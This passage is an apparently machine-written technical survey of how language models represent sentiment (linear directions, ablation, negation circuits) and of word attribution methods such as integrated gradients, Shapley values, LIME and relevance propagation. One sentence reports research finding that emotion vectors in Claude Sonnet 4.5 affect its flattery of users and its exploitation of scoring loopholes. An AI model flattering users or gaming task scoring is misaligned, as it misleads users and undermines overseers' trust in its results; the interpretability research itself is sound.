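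- Distributed alignment search (DAS) takes pairs of positive and negative texts and swaps their activations along a candidate direction. It then adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's output as much as possible.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and none had a similarity above 0.02 with a random direction. Pythia-2.8b gave similar results. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods find noisy versions of the same direction.

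That conclusion is weaker for some of their other models. In Gemma-2B, the k-means and probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.46. In StableLM-3B, the k-means and DAS directions had a similarity of 0.30. This is still far above chance, but it is hard to call two directions about 73 degrees apart the same.

The toy network, whose two inputs form a vector (x1, x2), gives a simple example of the mean difference. The positive text "good" is (1, 0). The negative texts, "not good" and "not", are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 1). Subtracting this average from the positive vector gives a mean difference of (0.5, −1), which is parallel to the network's hidden weights, (1, −2). The direction that separates the texts is therefore also the one this network uses. In a real model the two can differ, so researchers have to test whether the model uses a direction by changing its activations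 along that direction.

### Swapping and removing the direction

Let r be the vector at a token and d the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product r·d is a single number, which Tigges and colleagues call the sentiment activation. To swap sentiment between two texts, they replaced this number with the one from the other text, s·d, and left the rest of the vector unchanged:

r′ = r − (r·d)·d + (s·d)·d

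They tested this on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), using only phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly. The preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), gives the results for all five methods, each in its best layer:

| Direction from | Labels flipped, template reviews | Labels flipped, SST |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
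| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

A direction that DAS learns from a few dozen adjectives in one template can reverse more than half of the labels on real film-review phrases. The other methods flip at most a third as many. Directions with high cosine similarity can evidently differ a lot in their effect. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains the direction to change the output. Tigges and colleagues also warn that it can overfit and push activations outside their normal range.

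Ablation removes the differences in sentiment activation between texts. It replaces each r·d with its average m over the dataset:

r′ = r − (r·d)·d + m·d

In the toy network, the (unscaled) projection x1 − 2·x2 is 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", −2 for "not" and 0 for neither word, with an average of −0.5. Replacing each text's projection with this average makes the value before ReLU 0 and every score −1. The vector still identifies each text, because the values along the perpendicular direction, 2·x1 + x2, remain 2, 3, 1 and 0, but the network does not respond to these differences.

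For the main ablation experiment, Tigges and colleagues used Pythia-2.8b and SST reviews that contain a comma. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only the reviews the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then replaced activations in every layer with their averages.

| Replaced by its average | Change in score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 100% |
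| Random direction, all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Entire vector, commas only | −17% | 81% |

The preprint describes the same result as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy. Guessing would get 50% right, so 50 of the original 100 percentage points are above chance, and the ablation removes 38 of them (38/50 = 76%). On 2,000 full IMDb reviews, again all initially classified correctly, accuracy fell to 57%, a loss of 86% by the same calculation.

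These figures apply only to reviews that the model had classified correctly, so they are not shares of its overall accuracy. The comparison with random directions is also less demanding than it seems, because a vector with thousands of dimensions usually has only a small component along a random direction, and removing it hardly affects the network.

### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

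Tigges and colleagues found that the models collect sentiment information at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, as well as at the words that express it. They call this pattern the "summarization motif". Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the loss from removing it everywhere. Replacing the entire vectors at the commas reduced accuracy hardly any further, so most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

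Another experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to continue "Jack feels very". The researchers patched in value vectors from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention shares fixed, because otherwise the model could have attended less to the patched tokens. In Pythia-2.8b, patching only the phrases before the commas lowered the score by 38%, and patching only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%. Patching all the value vectors lowered it by 75%.

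The relative effects of punctuation and phrases vary between models. In Mistral-7B, punctuation had a far larger effect than the phrases (−100% against −16%), but in Gemma-2B it had a smaller one (−42% against −68%). The relative effects also depend on how much irrelevant text separates the preference from the question. In Pythia-2.8b, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

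Full stops can also be attention sinks, so a head that attends strongly to one may be reading a summary of the clause or adding a near-constant vector. Attention shares alone cannot distinguish these cases, but patching in values from another input can, because replacing a near-constant vector with a nearly identical one changes little.

For the template reviews, Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 through which sentiment reaches the last token. Three heads in layers 6 and 7 (counting from 0) copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second occurrence of "movie". Three in layers 8 and 9 read it there and pass it to the last token, and one of these also reads the adjective. The other three, in layers 10 and 11, read the adjective and the verb directly.

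When the researchers patched this circuit at the adjective and the verb, replacing entire vectors flipped 97% of the outputs, while replacing only the sentiment direction flipped 58%. So the direction carries much of the information these heads pass on, but other parts of the vectors matter as well.

In Pythia-2.8b, sentiment information in the stories takes more steps to reach the last token. Some attention heads read from the comma after "John hates parties," and write to the later tokens "John" and "feels". Heads then move the information from those two tokens to the last token. Several heads do both steps, which is possible because they are in different layers and later heads can use what earlier ones wrote.

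### Word polarity and negation, layer by layer

The sentiment activation of a word changes with its context. In the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative in GPT-2's first layers and become positive a few layers later, while "like" goes from positive to negative. Tigges and colleagues repeated this with 27 examples. Between the first and tenth layers, the sign at the negated word flipped in 78% to 100% of them, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction.

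Some of GPT-2's neurons write to this direction in response to particular kinds of negation. One in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, one in layer 5 to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 to "but" after "not bad". Tigges and colleagues traced the "hesitate" neuron's response to parts of the network including a layer 1 head, which attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". They describe these cases as anecdotal, and a handful of neurons does not fully account for negation.

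In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) examined the same small model one layer at a time, patching activations between constructed sentences. Hatua first tested word polarity on 1,000 cases. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the strongest effect in layers 0 to 3, especially at the word's position, and the effect varied little with the rest of the sentence. Hatua then tested the effect of context, including negation, sarcasm and intensifiers such as "extremely", on 8,000 pairs. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39%, and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

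Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects the polarity of words early and integrates their context late, but the method could produce much of this pattern. The study measured the effect of each patch on the answer of a linear probe on the last layer, not on the model's own output. A patch in layer 11 directly replaces activations that the probe reads, while a patch in layer 2 has to pass through nine more layers, which may dilute or overwrite it. Patches in late layers therefore tend to affect the probe's answer more, whatever the sentence contains.

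Early in the network, a word's polarity exists only at that word's position. Attention heads in later layers copy it to other tokens, so patching the word's own vector has less effect after that.

The plain word swaps among the 8,000 pairs, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", support this objection. The first experiment implies that their effect should be strongest in layers 0 to 3, but in the second experiment it peaks in layer 11.

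The paper's counts also conflict. Hatua lists 14 kinds of change but reports results for 15, with 8 peaking in layer 11 and 7 in layers 0 to 2. The switch between conditional and actual statements appears in both groups. Counting it only in the layer 11 group gives 8 and 6 out of 14, which matches the paper's percentages of 57% and 43%. The paper also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three most important for 13 kinds, but at least five of those 13 must be in the group that peaks in layers 0 to 2. Both claims can be true only if they use different measures of importance.

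The two studies of GPT-2 are compatible if the model adjusts a word's polarity for a preceding "not" in its early and middle layers, then moves the adjusted polarity towards the end of the text in its late layers. This would explain why negation neurons appear in layers 3 to 6, while patching has most of its effect on the final answer in later layers. It would not support the claim that the model computes negation in layers 8 to 11.

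### Probes and interventions in newer models

Probes detect sentiment even before a model has combined words in context. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining all of its tokens instead of writing from left to right. At layer 0, probe accuracy was already 81% to 82% in the two small models and 86% to 89% in the two with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy then peaked at 83% and 85% in the small models, one of which first dropped from 81.5% to 77.8%, and at about 98% in the large ones. It mostly levelled off in the upper layers. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) likewise found structure for emotions in the early layers of language models and a peak before the last layer.

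A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, and it may also learn part of the task itself, which researchers check with control tasks. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared probing with removal in two Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy, gratitude, anger and fear, from texts with emotion labels, and measured each SST-2 sentence along these directions in one layer. A probe that received only the eight resulting numbers reached 82% accuracy for the smaller model and 79% for the larger, compared with 89% and 91% for a probe on the full vector.

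Removing the entire emotion component from the sentence's tokens in that layer had much less effect. On 600 SST-2 sentences, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.0%, and the larger one's from 91.0% to 86.8%. These drops were far smaller than the 38 points in Pythia, but the interventions differed. Tigges and colleagues trained a direction to affect the output and removed it from every layer. Khan and colleagues chose their directions without sentiment labels and removed them only from the sentence's tokens. Earlier layers may already have copied the sentiment to other tokens.

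Khan and colleagues also measured how much a random ablation disturbs the network. In the smaller model, removing the emotion component changed the vectors by 4.7% of their squared length, but removing a random component with the same number of dimensions changed them by only 0.8%. They therefore scaled down the emotion removal until both disturbances were equal. On tweets, removing emotion still lowered accuracy more than removing a random component did, with a difference of 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. On SST-2 the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

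This comparison is fairer, but by the average figures, equal disturbance means removing only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger. A small loss of accuracy is therefore expected, and it does not show that the models don't use the rest of that component.

The same experiments suggest that a single dominant component can make directions hard to find in newer models. In both Qwen models, one component accounts for over 99% of the variation between neutral texts. In the smaller model, the direction from negative to positive emotions had a similarity of only 0.04 with the SST-2 sentiment direction. After Khan and colleagues removed the dominant component from the emotion directions, the similarity rose to 0.60. A similar component may also be why the five methods disagreed in StableLM and Gemma.

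There is less evidence on sentiment itself for the largest models. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Khan and colleagues, found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its preferences, its tendency to flatter users and its exploitation of loopholes in how tasks are scored. These effects on general behaviour don't show how the model decides whether a review is positive.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

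Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that generate text, but Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, studied a fine-tuned classifier. It is a RoBERTa-base model trained on tweets, and it labels 89% of them correctly. They sorted each layer's activations into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched positive and negative.

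On short tweets, the match was between 50% and 55% in layers 1 to 9, close to chance. It rose to between 61% and 76% in layer 10, depending on the clustering method, and to about 80% in layers 11 and 12. On long tweets, two of the three methods stayed near 54% until the last layer, where all three reached 81%. Within layer 11, nine of the twelve heads separated short tweets about as well as the full layer with at least some of the methods, while the other three stayed close to 50%. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, which fits the pruning results for attention heads.

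Sentiment may still be represented in layers 1 to 9 despite their low figures. Clustering picks up whatever differs most between texts, which may be their length or topic, while a probe can find a much weaker signal. The results suggest that in the last three layers, sentiment becomes one of the largest differences between texts.

A fine-tuned BERT has a sentiment direction in its last layer by construction. Its score is (w₊ − w₋)·v, plus any bias terms, where v is the final vector at the classification marker and w₊ and w₋ are the head's weights for the two labels. Removing the direction w₊ − w₋ from v would give every text the same score and reduce accuracy to chance, however the earlier layers work. Only experiments in earlier layers can reveal something that the head's formula does not already imply.

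Other findings may not carry over either. In BERT-type models, tokens attend in both directions, so the vector at "good" can also reflect a "not" that comes later in the sentence. Tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia can't attend to later ones, so a later token has to combine the two words. A fine-tuned classifier also learns to gather sentiment at its classification marker. Tigges and colleagues compare the commas in language models to this marker. The classifier may depend less on commas than Pythia does, so the 18-point loss is not a reliable estimate for it.

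### What a single direction leaves out

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the difference between positive and negative texts one direction captures. They used GPT-4o to write 3,536 texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. The texts gave each event a good and a bad outcome, and were written in four tones for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they then subtracted the vector of each negative text from that of its positive counterpart.

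On average, these differences point the same way. The average difference for new events had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the direction from the training events. For individual pairs, however, removing this direction left 83% to 91% of the difference's length. The remainder included consistent patterns for tone and audience. Adding a tone component to Llama's activations while it generated text changed the tone as intended, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

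The remainder can be large even when the direction captures most of the sentiment, because a positive and a negative text about the same event also use different words, and the vectors reflect that. In the toy network, "good" and "not good" differ by (0, 1), and removing the sentiment direction leaves 45% of the length of this difference, although the score depends only on that direction. Du and colleagues show that tone and audience affect how a model represents sentiment, but they do not test whether the model uses this information to choose a label.

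The sentiment direction contains the result of negation, but the heads and neurons that detect the negation operate outside it. For example, the sentiment activation at "doubt" reflects the "don't" before it. For sarcasm, it is unclear whether the direction contains even the result. Hatua included sarcastic sentences, but some of the pairs changed "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather". This changes the strength of the praise and leaves the sarcasm in place, so the patching effect may have little to do with recognising irony.

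The activation at a token can contain information about the sentiment a sentence will end with, as well as what it has expressed so far. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) trained small models to predict the final sentiment of a Reddit sentence from GPT-2's activations at each word. In a sentence that begins "I'd love to chat, but", the prediction changes from positive to negative at "but", before the sentence says anything negative.

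A single number also cannot distinguish a mixed review from a neutral one, since strong praise and strong criticism can cancel to zero. Tigges and colleagues found another direction that separates emotional words from neutral ones, and using both directions could solve this problem. Still, a review such as "superb acting, but a dull plot" may have a positive sentiment value at its comma and a negative one at its end. The label then depends on how later heads combine these values, which cannot be read from the two directions alone.

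## Which words does a prediction rest on?

In "superb acting, but a dull plot", some words raise the sentiment score and others lower it. Word attribution methods give every word a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. They define "contribution" differently, so they can give different numbers for the same text and model.

The table shows results for the toy network on "not good", which scores −1. The baseline is the empty text, which scores 0. A forward run computes a score, and a backward run computes how the score changes with each input.

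| Method | What it measures | "good" | "not" | Sum | Runs for n words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Effect of tiny changes to the text as it stands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation | Shares of the score, traced back layer by layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of tiny changes, averaged on the way from baseline to text | +1 | −2 | −1 | 20 to 1,000 of each |
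| Erasure | Effect of removing one word from the full text | 0 | −3 | −3 | n + 1 forward |
| Shapley values | Effect of adding the word, averaged over all orders | +1 | −2 | −1 | 2ⁿ forward |

### Gradients at the text and on the way to it

The gradient of the score for an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

contribution of word i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

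In BERT, x_i is an embedding of 768 numbers. Each number has its own gradient, and the word's contribution is the sum of the 768 products.

For "not good", the toy's value before ReLU is −0.5. A slight change to either input leaves it below zero, so the score stays at −1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both contributions. For "good" alone, the hidden unit is on, and the gradients are 2 for "good" and −4 for "not". "Good" contributes 1·2 = 2, and the absent "not" contributes 0·(−4) = 0.

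The two zeros for "not good" correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, but they don't help explain why the label is negative, a problem called saturation. (They also don't add up to −1, because the method leaves out what the bias terms add.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates saturation with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. BERT's GELU is smooth like this function, so saturation in BERT usually means small gradients rather than exact zeros.

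Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids relying on a single point. It moves from the baseline x′ to the text x in a straight line and averages the gradients on the way:

contribution of word i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For "not good", both inputs equal α at each point on the line, so the value before ReLU is α − 2α + 0.5 = 0.5 − α. The hidden unit is on for the first half of the line, where the gradients are 2 and −4, and off for the second half, where both are 0. The average gradients are therefore 1 and −2, which are also the contributions because both inputs change by 1.

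These add up to −1, the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so completeness holds only approximately. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared versions with 100 and 1,000 steps. With 100 steps, the toy example gives 0.98 and −1.96. With a single step, taken at the text itself, it gives 0 and 0 again, because with a zero baseline this is the same as gradient times input.

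### Removing and adding words

Erasure needs no gradients. It removes one word and measures the change:

contribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "good", the toy's score stays at −1, so "good" gets −1 − (−1) = 0. Without "not", the score is 2, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3. The two values sum to −3, although the full text scores only 1 below the baseline. They don't have to sum to that difference, because each value compares the full text with a different shorter one.

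Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For words, one starts from the baseline, adds the words one at a time and records how much each changes the score. The Shapley value is a word's average change over all possible orders. As a formula, with n words and S standing for any set of words that excludes i:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

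The factorials give the probability that exactly the words in S come before i in a random order. The toy's text has only two orders:

| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0 → 2, so +2 | 2 → −1, so −3 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 → −1, so 0 | 0 → −1, so −1 |
| Average | +1 | −2 |

The table also shows why the methods disagree. "Good" adds 2 points when "not" is absent and nothing when "not" is present, and no single number can express both effects. Erasure gives the effect of "good" when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages the two effects.

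Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here by coincidence. If the toy's hidden bias term were 0.25 instead of 0.5, "good" would still be positive and both texts with "not" would still be negative, but the hidden unit would switch off a quarter of the way along the line. Integrated gradients would give +0.5 and −1, while the Shapley values would be +1 and −1.5. Both pairs add up to −0.5, the new difference from the baseline, so we can't use completeness to choose between the methods.

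Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of words. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) uses versions of SST and IMDb that average 18 tokens per sentence and 183 per review. For an SST sentence of average length, erasure takes 19 runs of the model and exact Shapley values take 262,144. For an IMDb review of average length, erasure takes 184 runs and exact Shapley values would take about 10⁵⁵.

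KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, estimates Shapley values from a sample of these combinations. It fits a formula that assigns each word a fixed number and predicts a text's score as the baseline's score plus the numbers of the words present. A text that keeps k of the n words counts with the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the formula has to match both exactly.

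In the toy example, this fixes the starting point at 0 and makes the two numbers add up to −1. The remaining texts, "good" and "not", score 2 and −1 and have equal weights. The numbers 2 and −1 would fit both texts but add up to 1 instead of −1, so the best fit lowers each by 1. This gives +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", which are the Shapley values.

LIME also fits a formula of this kind, but it gives more weight to texts that resemble the original and does not have to match any score exactly. With weights of 1 for the full text, 1/2 for each one-word text and 1/4 for the empty text, the best fit gives "good" +0.67 and "not" −2.33. As the weights favour similar texts more strongly, these numbers approach 0 and −3, the erasure values. LIME's results therefore depend on how narrowly the researcher defines "similar".

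Researchers also choose how LIME samples texts. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), LIME first sets the number of words to remove, then picks them with equal probability. Rahulamathavan and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP typically run the model on thousands of altered sentences. By contrast, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, say an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 forward runs or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Smaller samples are faster, but the estimates vary more between runs.

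### Tracing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and distributes it backwards. Each unit passes the amount it receives, its relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a layer that computes z_j = Σ_i W_ij·x_i + b_j, input i receives

R_i = Σ_j [W_ij·x_i / (z_j + ε)] · R_j

where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero.

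For "good", the toy model's score of 2 is the sum of 3 from the hidden unit and −1 from a bias term, so the hidden unit receives a relevance of 3. The hidden unit's value of 1.5 is the sum of 1 from the word and 0.5 from another bias term, so "good" receives two thirds of the 3, which is 2. For "not good", the hidden unit's value is 0, so neither word receives any relevance.

These values are the same as those from gradient times input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this form of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from the effect of ε.

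Transformers need additional rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Its solution, often called CP-LRP, treats the attention shares as constants and sends all relevance to the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the feed-forward parts.

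Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this ignores how the model arrived at the attention shares. If "not" affects the score by changing how much attention "good" receives, CP-LRP gives it no credit for that. AttnLRP adds rules for the missing steps:

- A function of a single number, such as GELU, passes its relevance on unchanged.
- A product passes half of its relevance to each factor. This applies to the attention shares and values, and to the queries and keys.
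- Softmax passes z_i·(R_i − a_i·Σ_j R_j) to the query-key result z_i, where a_i is the attention share and R_i the relevance that the share received. Any relevance left over goes to a constant.

The constant in the last rule reflects the fact that softmax produces equal shares, not zeros, when all its inputs are 0.

The toy model has no attention, so this example uses a single attention head. Suppose its query-key results are 3 for "not" and 1 for "good", which give attention shares of 88% and 12%. If the values are −1 for "not" and +1 for "good", and there are no bias terms, the head's output, taken here as the score, is −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76.

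AttnLRP first divides this output equally between shares and values. "Not" contributed −0.88, so its share and its value receive −0.44 each, while the share and value of "good" receive 0.06 each. The softmax rule then converts the relevance of the shares into −0.31 for the query-key result of "not" and 0.10 for that of "good", and assigns the remaining −0.17 to the constant. Half of each result's relevance goes to the token that supplied the key, and half to the token that supplied the query, whose vector the head is updating.

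| | "not" | "good" | Token being updated | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | −0.60 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.76 |
| CP-LRP | −0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |

All of this takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient. At GELU, for instance, the slope is replaced by the ratio of output to input, so an input of 1 gives 0.84 instead of 1.08.

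A weakness of the rule for products is that its attributions depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't change the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three inputs multiplied together, 2·3·4 = 24. If the network computes (2·3)·4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2·(3·4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Erasure gives 24 to each input in both cases, because replacing any of them with 0 makes the product 0.

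Integrated gradients and Shapley values also depend only on the function that the network computes. Standard attention has a softmax between its two matrix products, which prevents simply regrouping them as in this example. You et al. therefore trained a small network without softmax to recognise handwritten digits and computed its attention in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

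### What the baseline changes

Integrated gradients divides the difference between two scores, so its result depends on both. For "not good" in the toy network, three baselines give three different answers:

| Baseline | Its score | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average of the four texts (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

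The average baseline already scores −1, and the hidden unit stays off along the whole path from that baseline to the text, so there is no change in score to divide among the words. With "good" as the baseline, only "not" changes, and it gets the same −3 as under erasure. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the baseline with the product of two inputs. They argue that it is a problem only if researchers omit which baseline they used or present the result as the only correct one.

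A real model has no obvious equivalent of (0, 0). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, and for text it suggests the zero vector, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But the zero vector is not any word's embedding. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern, which the paper suggests may be due to the zero baseline.

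Another candidate is the padding token, which fills up short texts so that a model can process several texts at once. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against it because its vector is untrained and could by chance lie close to a particular word. The paper prefers the mask token, which stands in for all kinds of hidden words during pretraining. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but its reason is that training may have changed the padding vector.

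That paper also measured a model's output for texts made up entirely of one of the two tokens:

| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask token is close to neutral in texts of 25 tokens or more, but not in short ones. "The film is not good." has eight tokens in BERT, so the score of its masked version is worth checking before treating that version as a neutral starting point. Standard fine-tuning on reviews doesn't include mask tokens, so a classifier may respond to them differently from the pretrained model.

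Models that generate text from left to right don't have even this option. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, they have not learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. A researcher can still use either as a baseline, but it is then harder to say what the attribution is relative to.

Erasure and Shapley values both require a decision about how to handle "absent" words. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* replaces a word with the mask token, while You and colleagues keep the other tokens from attending to it. A third option is to fill the gap with likely words and average the scores. For "The film is ___ good", these might include "very", "really" and "not". This measures what the original word adds to what the context already suggests, rather than the effect of removing it. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers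 disagree about which is better. Fixed replacements can produce texts unlike any the model has seen, while likely replacements can credit a word for information it shares with its neighbours.

### From word pieces to words

BERT's tokenizer may split a word into several pieces, each with its own attribution. Interpreto shows whole words by default because its developers consider pieces and special markers hard to interpret. With integrated gradients, the scores of a word's pieces can be added together, since the method already sums hundreds of numbers for each token and the total over the text stays the same. The classification marker and the separator can also receive scores, so if a display leaves them out, the remaining scores may not add up to the full difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

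Adding up the erasure effects of a word's pieces can misstate the effect of the whole word. Suppose the toy's two inputs were pieces of one word. Erasing them separately changes the score by 0 and −3, which add up to −3, but erasing both at once changes it by only −1. Measuring the whole word's effect therefore requires erasing all its pieces together. Shapley values have a similar problem in longer texts, where treating two pieces as one word changes the set of possible orders and can change every word's value.

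Some programs also discard the signs of the attributions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* reduces each token's integrated gradients to a length, which is never negative. These lengths can show that "not" matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the score, and they no longer add up to the difference in scores.

The user can also choose whether to divide a label's score or its probability among the words. Interpreto uses the raw score by default, because softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all the labels. For a sentiment classifier, subtracting each word's attribution for the "negative" score from its attribution for the "positive" score gives its attribution for the log-odds. This holds for gradient times input, integrated gradients, erasure and Shapley values, but not for LIME if it selects a different set of words for each label.

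### Attributions for real classifiers

Poché and colleagues apply LIME to a BERT model that distinguishes six emotions. For the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", the model predicts "joy", and LIME attributes this mainly to "thrilled". The example shows the contributions as coloured highlights instead of numbers, so a reader cannot tell how much the other words contribute or whether all the contributions add up to the model's output.

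You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment and measured how closely each method's word scores correlated with those from erasure. They report the results for whole datasets rather than single sentences. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

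On SST, the simpler form of relevance propagation agrees with erasure much better than AttnLRP does, mostly because of how it treats the middle and later layers. A low correlation with erasure does not make a method wrong, since erasure gives "good" a score of zero in "not good". The correlations may also be affected by how You and colleagues scaled each text's scores to add up to 1, which reverses every sign if the original sum is negative. If that happened for one method but not for erasure, the correlation for that text would have the wrong sign.

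### Is attention an explanation?

Attention shares show which tokens each vector takes information from, and the model computes them anyway, so they are a tempting explanation for its predictions. Researchers began debating in 2019 whether they actually explain them.

Sun and Lu's model makes it easy to follow. It has a single attention layer directly on the word embeddings, and its score is

s = Σ_j a_j·s_j

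where a_j is the attention share of word j and s_j is its polarity, the score it would produce on its own. Suppose "the" has a polarity of 0 and "superb" a polarity of 4, and each gets half of the attention. The score is 2, and all of it comes from "superb", although the attention shares are equal. An attention share says how much of a word's value enters the sum, but the contribution also depends on what that value is.

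The main argument against attention as an explanation, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, is that different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. If "superb" and "wonderful" both have a polarity of 2, a text with just these two words scores 2 however the model divides its attention between them. Sun and Lu describe two 2019 studies with similar conclusions. Jain and Wallace found that attention does not always match the importance of words, and Serrano and Smith concluded that it is only a noisy predictor of importance and should not count as a justification for a decision.

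Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that attention may still be one plausible explanation among several, and that an alternative pattern counts against it only if the model could plausibly have produced that pattern. This is a fair point for transformers, which compute attention shares from learned queries and keys. A pattern that a researcher writes in by hand may give the same label even if the trained model would never compute it. But attention still doesn't measure contribution. In the example with "the" and "superb", the model itself computes the equal shares, and they are misleading.

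How well attention matches importance also depends on training. Sun and Lu showed mathematically that strongly polar words tend to attract attention if the number that divides the query-key dot products (8 in BERT-base) is a suitable size. If it is too large, positive and negative words can get attention scores of opposite signs. The model may then attend strongly to praise and hardly at all to criticism, or the reverse. Their analysis covers only the simple model, but it suggests two classifiers with similar accuracy could differ in how informative their attention is.

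Attention is harder to interpret in BERT-base, which has 144 heads, each with its own pattern. After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a head in layer 8 that attends to the position of "film" may be using information about the sentiment of "good". Attention rollout is meant to account for this mixing. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace attention back to the input tokens, but it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers.

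Attention also has no sign. Achtibat and colleagues point out that it is not specific to a class, so one attention map would have to explain both "positive" and "negative". Attention sinks can make attention an even worse explanation, since they receive large shares of the attention although their values hardly vary from text to text.

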